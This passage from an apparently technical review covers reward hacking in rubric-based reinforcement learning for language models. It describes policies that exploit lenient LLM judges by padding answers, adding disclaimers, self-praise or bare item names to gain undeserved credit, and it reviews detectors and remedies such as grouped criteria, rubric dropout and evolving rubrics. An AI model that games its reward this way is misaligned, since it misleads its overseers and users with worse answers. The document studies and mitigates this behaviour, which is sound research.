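| GRPO, rubric by a language model with the reference | 35.9 |
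| GRPO, rubric by physicians | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between the plain rating and the best rubric. A rubric written without the reference improves on the reference-based rating by only 0.3 points, although the paper describes even its weakest rubric as significantly better. Much of a rubric's value therefore seems to come from the expert knowledge in it.

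GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's lenient marking would have scored well there too. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more reliable evidence because multiple-choice answers can be checked against an answer key, but it is much smaller.

### When the judge marks criteria wrongly

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains remain under stricter marking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge, keeping everything else the same.

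A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the trained policies' answers against the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria for answers from the starting model, while GPT-OSS-120B had agreed on 92 per cent in both fields.

The researchers measured what they call the exploitation rate on 300 test prompts per field, every 25 training steps. They looked at criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

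$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in R_t}w_c}{\sum_{c\in N_t}w_c}$$

Here *N*_t is the set of criteria, across all test prompts, that the judge newly credits at step *t*. *R*_t is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and *w*_c is the weight of criterion *c*. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40 per cent. Criteria that only some panel members reject don't count as rejected, which keeps the estimate conservative.

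| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, the panel found that the answers did not meet nearly two thirds of the newly credited criteria. The weak judge's score kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. Exploitation rose similarly in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

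The exploitation rate can also rise without any new exploitation, because a doubtful criterion that loses its credit at one checkpoint and regains it at the next counts as new again. Once real improvement slows, these repeats make up more of the total. But HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, also declined in the weak-judge run. They rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

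Some of the rejected credits under the strong judge may be reasonable differences of opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical experts, and scored each model on the average of how well it identified met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, about the same as the panel members (79.7 to 80.9), and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The two judges were only about four points apart on ordinary answers but produced very different training runs, probably because training moves the policy towards the answers that a judge marks too generously.

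The researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had language models classify the mistakes. The examples here are invented:

| Judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a criterion when only part of it is met | 36.0% | The criterion requires two warning signs, and the reply names one |
| Treats something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires a reason for seeing a doctor, and the reply only recommends a visit |
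| Accepts a related idea or the right topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires advice to go today, and the reply discusses when people usually see doctors |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a compound criterion into separate items could prevent some of the first kind, but it would make the rubric longer.

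### A stopping signal without a second judge

Marking every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers. Then they compare how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,C)}\right]$$

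*C* is the rubric and |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens. The researchers call Δ the self-internalization gap. It is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with the weak judge it did not show when the panel's score had peaked. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel score. Following the training judge lost 0.45 to 1.81 per cent, which is also small.

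When the starting model was given the medical rubric, the panel scored its answers 0.75, about twice the weak-judge policy's best score without the rubric. The starting model could already write most of what the rubrics required, and training partly taught it to guess those requirements.

The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. In medicine, with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the last checkpoint, but judges not shown the rubric preferred the starting model.

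### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\,b$$

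A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main runs, α was 0.5, a large bonus given that the researchers counted any ordinary score above 0.5 as success. "Unbiased" means only that the score has no planted bias. It may still have other biases because it comes from a language model.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with four planted preferences: particular words, a fixed format, blessings, and praise of the answer itself. The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight runs. It didn't learn to add blessings to instruction-following answers or to use the fixed format in health answers, perhaps because it rarely produced either by chance.

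To explain the timing, the researchers computed an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. They divided the odds that a successful answer had the rewarded feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one had it.

| Task and planted preference | Odds ratio | Step where exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
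| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, exploitation began earlier when the feature was more common in successful answers, plausibly because training for real quality also makes such a feature more frequent and gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

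Training with the self-praise bonus also lowered benchmark scores below those of the starting model. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. On IFBench, the scores in the same order were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether other language models could find the exploitation in training records without seeing the separate scores. Their agent, which compared early answers with late ones, found it in all six runs. A simpler monitor that read individual checkpoints missed it in three. A pleasant closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer, and a reader may notice the problem only when every answer ends the same way.

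### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward a worse answer if the rubric doesn't cover that answer's flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three panel models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against its starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. The published table of verdicts, which excludes ties, gives 86.3 and 82.2 per cent.

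The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges' prompt still listed the five specific qualities and instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it describes the trained model's main fault, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller margin.

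To look for the cause, the researchers classified 12,956 rubric criteria. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Those that rewarded correctness or the absence of unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent.

| What the criterion requires | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after training (%) |
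|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| A style of presentation | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Absence of particular content | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Correct information | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

The imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. The biggest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer without getting better at medicine.

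Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training, and the number of false claims rose. But the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to how many of these presence criteria an answer met. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from answers containing more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before.

On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. The prompts themselves are a more likely reason for the smaller drop than HealthBench's grading criteria, since answers to them also grew less. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to those criteria, which are more balanced and give 22.5 per cent of the weight to correctness and the absence of unwanted content. But the criteria can't explain the smaller drop in the overall rating, because neither the training nor the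 rubric-free judges used them.

The link between unbalanced rubrics and worse answers is a correlation. The researchers did not train with more penalties in the rubric, so they couldn't show how much of the loss in quality adding them would prevent. Other remedies change the rubric during training. Rubric Dropout leaves out random criteria, and evolving rubrics add new ones.

### Easy points in place of the main decision

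*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies the weighted sum as another cause. Because the points add up, a policy that misses the most important advice can make up the lost points by adding easier material, as reply A does in the table above.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 GRPO steps without a KL penalty, with Doubao-mini as a separate judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policy on two measures. *Rubric coverage* is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear or lost among other advice.

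Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The figures after training are averages of three runs. Appropriateness also fell by more than half in an eight-billion-parameter model, from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, more than half the decline happened in the first 50 steps, so stopping somewhat early would not have avoided it.

One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. One criterion was not to bury an emergency referral in a long answer.

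The researchers also tested the reward before any training. They edited the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
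| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, with the same meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score eight times as much as removing the key advice lowered it. A policy could therefore raise its score by dropping the advice and inserting a medical term.

### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Let *q*_i be 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i*, and let *I*_k be the criteria in group *k*. The reward is

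$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k\tilde w_k},\qquad \tilde w_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

Suppose a group has three criteria, each with weight 1. The policy meets two easy ones 90 per cent of the time and the hard one 20 per cent of the time, independently. Under the weighted sum, raising any one rate by ten percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected points. With grouping, the same increase adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.24, for the hard criterion and 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.05, for an easy one, so the policy gains most by improving on the criterion it usually misses.

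ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as a rule that the group fails if the answer delays urgent care. A language model does this once, before training. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

Points still add up across groups. One training prompt came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its 32 criteria became four groups. The group for recognizing an emergency has a weight of 59, the group for listing possible causes has 118, and the other two have 36 and 20. An answer that failed to send the person for urgent care could still earn about three quarters of the points.

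Grouping also depends on a judge that can check several requirements at once. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the most common type of error was giving credit for criteria that were only partly met, so a lenient judge could undo much of the benefit of grouping.

### What changed the result and what didn't

The central experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed how the judge combined them. Other runs kept the weighted sum and changed something else. These are the medical results for the 4B model:

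| Reward or control | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL weight 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL weight 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
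| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, KL weight 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Grouping the criteria without changing them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. The holistic score, which Gunjal and colleagues had already proposed, did as well as ProRubric in medicine without regrouping. Both also raised coverage, so the gain in appropriateness did not come from the model learning less.

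Shorter answers recovered only 1.1 points. Length alone can't explain the differences, because the grouped criteria produced longer answers than this control and still scored higher on appropriateness. But the researchers go a little too far in concluding that length is not the cause. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, so the control doesn't show what would happen at the original length.

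A KL weight of 0.04 restored most of the appropriateness by keeping the policy close to the starting model, but it also removed two thirds of the coverage gain. A weight of 0.01 was worse, with low appropriateness and hardly any gain in coverage. The penalty worked better with ProRubric. At 0.01, the policy lost six points of appropriateness and kept almost half of ProRubric's coverage gain.

SFT on example answers released with the rubric collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the starting model, and matched ProRubric's HealthBench coverage. Each example was the best of six samples by rubric score. Mild selection by rubric score therefore need not damage answers, though the comparison changed the source of the answers as well as the training method. However, SFT lowered the 8B model's GPQA-Diamond score from 42.9 to 31.0, while the weighted sum and ProRubric both raised it.

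ProRubric with a single group has the opposite problem to easy points. Its all-or-nothing reward gave every response the same score in about two thirds of GRPO groups, so those prompts provided no learning signal. This version matched the full method on appropriateness but had lower coverage, 33.5 against 35.0.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The damage varies by field. To compare fields, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a different measure of appropriateness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the same four general criteria to 200 prompts in each field. The criteria are whether an answer addresses the main request first, suits the user, avoids redundant material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how much each of two edits raised the weighted sum before training, on a scale of 0 to 100.

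| Field | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Pay for naming an item | Pay for extra substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In medicine, a policy could earn points just by naming items. The science criteria often required a derivation, so naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. But all four rewards gave credit for relevant material that no criterion required, and the resulting answers became less focused in medicine, science and dialogue.

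Writing doesn't fit this explanation. Its reward gave nearly as much credit for extra material as the medical one did, yet appropriateness improved. The researchers don't settle on a reason, but suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. The starting model also had its lowest score in writing, 38.9, so it had more room to improve there. Extra detail can often help a story, but it can keep a worried parent from quickly finding the important instruction.

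The rubrics also differ between fields. Science prompts averaged 7.5 criteria, including penalties, while the others had 27 to 32, all positive. With only four fields, the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric. In science, grouping the criteria in their original wording or using a holistic score recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The way points are combined is therefore a weaker explanation in science than in medicine.

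### Missing penalties or the weighted sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the worse answers to rubrics that leave out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes them mainly to the weighted sum and has the stronger experimental evidence, because it changed the sum while keeping the criteria fixed. But about two thirds of the medical loss remained after that change.

An additional test in the same study supports both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking:

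| Reward | Appropriateness without the criterion | Appropriateness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

With the weighted sum, adding one missing requirement raised the score by 8.2 points, about as much as grouping the original criteria did. Adding it to ProRubric brought a further gain, so the two changes seem to address partly different problems. The new criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures, so its benefit might be smaller on an independent test. Even with both changes, the policy still scored 11 points below the starting model.

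Both studies also rely on language models for their gold scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared the starting model with the policy trained on the weighted sum, without seeing any rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the starting model, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers:

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
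|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In science, the two judges reached almost opposite conclusions about the trained policy's answers, which were more complete but less focused than the starting model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro generally preferred them, and GPT-5.6-luna generally did not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall preferences also conflicted with its separate ratings for redundancy. Among the trained policy's science answers that it preferred overall, at most 1 per cent passed its redundancy test, compared with 35 to 42 per cent of the starting model's answers. Whether training made the science answers worse depends on which judge is used and what it is asked.

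The medical result is better supported, because the judges in both studies preferred the starting model when they were given no rubric. The researchers also checked their judges against experts on individual criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the average of 0.65 among physicians. But physicians didn't compare answers from before and after training in either study, so we don't know how large a loss they would see.

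## Rewards that change during training

A rubric usually stays the same throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes its faults easier to exploit. If a policy learns that opening with a bulleted summary satisfies the criterion "well organized", later updates keep reinforcing the habit. Because such generic criteria recur across prompts, the same shortcut earns reward on many of them. Several methods therefore change the reward during training, so that a shortcut may stop working after the policy has learned it.

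New criteria introduced during training can take away the reward for a shortcut that satisfies only a few of the old ones, but they don't correct a judge that gives undeserved credit on almost any criterion.

### Leaving out random criteria

Rubric Dropout removes a random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. If *m*_k is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward is

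$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

where *w*_k is the criterion's weight and *c*_k the judge's verdict. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call and the program ignores some of the verdicts, so the method adds no judging cost.

The program must score all the answers in a group on the same random subset of criteria, so that identical answers always get the same score. In the earlier example of the woman with the tight chest, reply B told her when to call an ambulance but didn't mention stress. Suppose the policy writes reply B twice. If the program leaves out the ambulance criterion for one copy and the stress criterion for the other, the copies score 0.47 and 0.86. In a group of two, GRPO would give these identical texts advantages of −1 and +1.

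On average, dropout doesn't change what the reward favors. Let *u* be the number of weighted points by which an answer beats its group's average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the program drops each criterion with probability *f*, and δ_k is the answer's lead over the group on criterion *k*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

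Suppose one answer leads by a full point on a single criterion, while another leads by a tenth of a point on each of ten. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by half a point on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The noisier signal should slow learning from the first answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It also implies a weakness, because a trick that wins a little false credit on many criteria gets the same steady signal as a real improvement across them.

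### What dropout changed

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models on two separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, and this served as the gold score. In the 8B medical run without dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same benchmark rose to 72 per cent.

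These are the gold scores for the 8B model, in per cent:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Across all three sizes, dropout raised the late gold score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The medical gain is doubtful because it came from a 4B run that averaged 26.2, compared with 23.2 without dropout, and a second run with the same settings averaged only 23.1. Chance differences between runs can therefore be as large as the gain itself. The science gain at 8B is more than twice as large, but it rests on one run per setting.

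Dropout barely raised the peaks. The medical run without dropout peaked at 31.2 per cent, higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout therefore mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training, and it only reduces the later decline. By step 600, the science score had fallen from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with about 30 per cent of the criteria dropped, and 16.4 points with about half dropped. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer also reached the length limit, so cut-off text may explain some of that run's loss.

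Rubrics often repeat one requirement in different words. A training rubric about a child's elbow injury has three criteria on how rare the injury becomes after age five. If the program independently drops each criterion half the time, all three disappear together in only about one step in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears about half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker 4B medical run with ordinary dropout, and the stronger one beat both Block Dropout runs.

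### Writing new criteria from recent answers

Dropout can only choose among criteria written before training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of candidate answers during training and derives new criteria from their differences. New criteria are needed because initial rubrics describe what a good answer should contain better than what it should avoid, the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. In one example, a rubric about testing for carbon dioxide gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky, and an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks.

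*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes answers with citations. Its method, Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER), keeps the initial criteria and adds new ones based on differences between the policy's answers. It keeps only the added criteria that produce the largest differences in score among the current answers.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only criteria that no longer separate the answers. A criterion on which all eight answers to a prompt get full marks adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect the advantages. GPT-5.4 reads the answers and replaces up to three such criteria with checks for differences that the rest of the rubric misses. The training judge then marks the same eight answers on the new criteria before the policy is updated. Each revision therefore needs extra calls to both models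 but no new answers.

In one case, all eight video scripts contained everything the user had requested, so the replacement criterion was whether the story explained its own events. In one script, the ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained, and the script scored zero.

Tian, Xu and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen3 model to write such scripts and averaged the results of four runs. On a scale of 0 to 100, the starting model scored 63.7, and training with a fixed rubric for each prompt raised this to 72.0. Replacement criteria raised it to 74.0 when they described desired qualities and to 75.8 when they described flaws to avoid. GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and graded the test, which favors the method. But in a small blind test, five computer science students also compared 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority preferred the policy trained on flaw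 criteria in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric policy in 13. On WritingBench, a separate policy trained with flaw criteria scored 8.34 out of 10, compared with 8.26 for a fixed rubric.

A lenient judge can give all eight answers full marks on a criterion that some of them don't meet, and RARE could then remove a requirement that the policy had only learned to fake. The new criteria can also stop distinguishing between answers. Of 846 that had distinguished between answers and reappeared unchanged in the second pass through the data, 24.5 per cent were criteria on which all eight answers then got full marks.

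### Changing the scoring rules too

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model revise both the criteria and how they are combined into a score. For example, if an answer contains invented statistics, adding a criterion against them to a long sum may hardly lower its score, while a separate penalty can lower it a lot.

Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and their scores. If it finds a fault in the scoring system, it proposes several revisions. The program then scores the same stored answers with the current system and with each revision. It adopts a revision only if it corrects the fault while preserving the scores of sound answers and the score differences within each group. Diagnosing faults and rescoring the stored answers with every revision require extra computation.

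The policy was again a 4B Qwen3 model, and the scores here average three language-model judges:

| Training | WritingBench | Role-play (CoSER) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| EvoRS, revising criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS, full method | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final EvoRS reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

The last row tests most directly whether the reward needs to change. Li, Chen and colleagues reused the scoring system that EvoRS had reached by the end of training, keeping it unchanged throughout a new run. If EvoRS worked only by finding a better reward, this run should have done at least as well as the full method, but it scored five points lower on role-play. One possible reason is that the final system targets faults in answers from late in training and is worse at telling good early answers from bad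 ones. On writing, however, the full method beat a fixed rubric by only half a point.

RLER did worse than fixed per-prompt rubrics in both studies, scoring 70.4 against 72.0 on video scripts and 56.2 against 56.5 on WritingBench. Both teams tested it as a rival to their own method, on tasks unlike the web research it was built for. Its rule for selecting criteria may still be a weakness, because scores can vary widely due to judge noise as well as quality. Yang, Guo and colleagues found a similar problem with POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ most. Late in training, its medical gold score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, though they tested a simplified version and the gap is within the variation between runs.

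### A critic that names one likely failure

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, count an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement, so one failure is enough to reject it. A second language model, the critic, reads the answer and names the requirement most likely to fail. An external validator then checks that requirement alone. With *R*(*x*, *y*, *c*) equal to 1 if answer *y* meets requirement *c*, and 0 otherwise, training seeks

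$$\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

The policy gets a point if its answer passes the check, and the critic gets one if the answer fails. The two models take turns training on these results, using preference pairs instead of GRPO. Training the critic takes extra compute, but the validator makes far fewer checks.

In the main test, the policy wrote eight-sentence biographies and the validator compared claims with Wikipedia. The share of correct claims from an 8B Qwen3 model rose from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent with about 77,000 validator calls. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7 per cent with about 439,000 calls.

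To test whether the critic had to keep learning, Wu and colleagues froze it in a run with the 4B model:

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7 |

With the frozen critic, a slightly higher share of the policy's claims were correct, but partly because it wrote fewer claims. With the trained critic, the policy stated more correct facts than before training. In a programming experiment, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39 per cent.

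Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories. But a validator can't use a reference work to check a critic's complaint that an ending is flat, so the validator would have to be another judge that makes its own errors.

### Adding criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts training with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the older ones split the rest equally, so when four are active, each older one carries a sixth.

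A frozen copy of the starting model compares the answers in pairs on each criterion. An answer's score on a criterion is the share of other answers it beats, and its reward is the weighted average of its scores across the criteria. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so each prompt needs 28 comparisons at first and 364 once 13 criteria are active.

The researchers chose the 100-step interval after training policies on single criteria for 200 steps. The policies kept improving on their criteria, but overall story quality peaked near step 100 and then fell. Adding a criterion at that point is meant to redirect training before quality declines.

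With the full method, a 4B Qwen3 model kept improving past 1,000 steps, while training on a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the starting model, and preferred the trained model's 70.5 per cent of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the changing rubric, but the ablations give a better idea of it. The first two columns show win rates against the starting model on two story benchmarks, judged by GPT-5.2, and the last shows the improvement on HealthBench.

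| Reward | FictionBench (%) | Creative Writing v3 (%) | HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, each answer scored separately | 57.5 | 61.1 | +8.3 |
| The same, with random criteria left out | 65.7 | 55.4 | – |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6 | 68.2 | – |
| Growing rubric, each answer scored separately | 55.7 | 61.4 | +13.4 |
| Growing rubric, pairwise comparison | 73.9 | 69.3 | +14.6 |

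For stories, most of the gain came from comparing answers in pairs. Gradually adding criteria raised the win rate by only one to four points with pairwise comparison, and made little difference without it. Leaving out random criteria helped on one story benchmark and hurt on the other. In health, most of the gain came from adding criteria gradually. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so a judge can score each answer reliably on its own.

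The order of the criteria may matter more than any of these choices. Three random orders gave win rates of 51.4, 62.1 and 72.1 per cent on Creative Writing v3, a wider range than the whole column in the table covers.

### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the shortcuts before the policy learns them. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, which a separate quality judge confirms. A repair model then revises the rubric. They keep the revision only if it lowers the bad answer's score and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. In one example, the original rubric checked only whether the answer named the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but placed France in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks France's location.

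The process runs for at most seven rounds per prompt, and the rubric then stays fixed, so the computation needed for repAIRS doesn't grow with the length of training. On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics agreed with the reference preferences 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. Agreement was 72.8 per cent without the instruction to attack the rubric, so looking for exploits helped more than writing and examining ordinary answers. In later reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

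Many of the answer pairs concern mathematics, programming or factual knowledge, where defects are easier to confirm than in a story. The attacker also has to predict what a policy will do after hundreds of updates, whereas RARE and EvoRS use answers the policy has already written.

### Does the error disappear or take longer to exploit?

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested whether dropout merely postpones the decline by extending their 8B runs to two full passes through the training prompts. The gap in gold score persisted. They also compared the runs at points where GPT-4o-mini gave them equal amounts of undeserved credit. After the first pass, the medical policy trained with dropout had the higher gold score at every such point, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. Dropout seems to do slightly more than slow the decline, though each condition had only one run.

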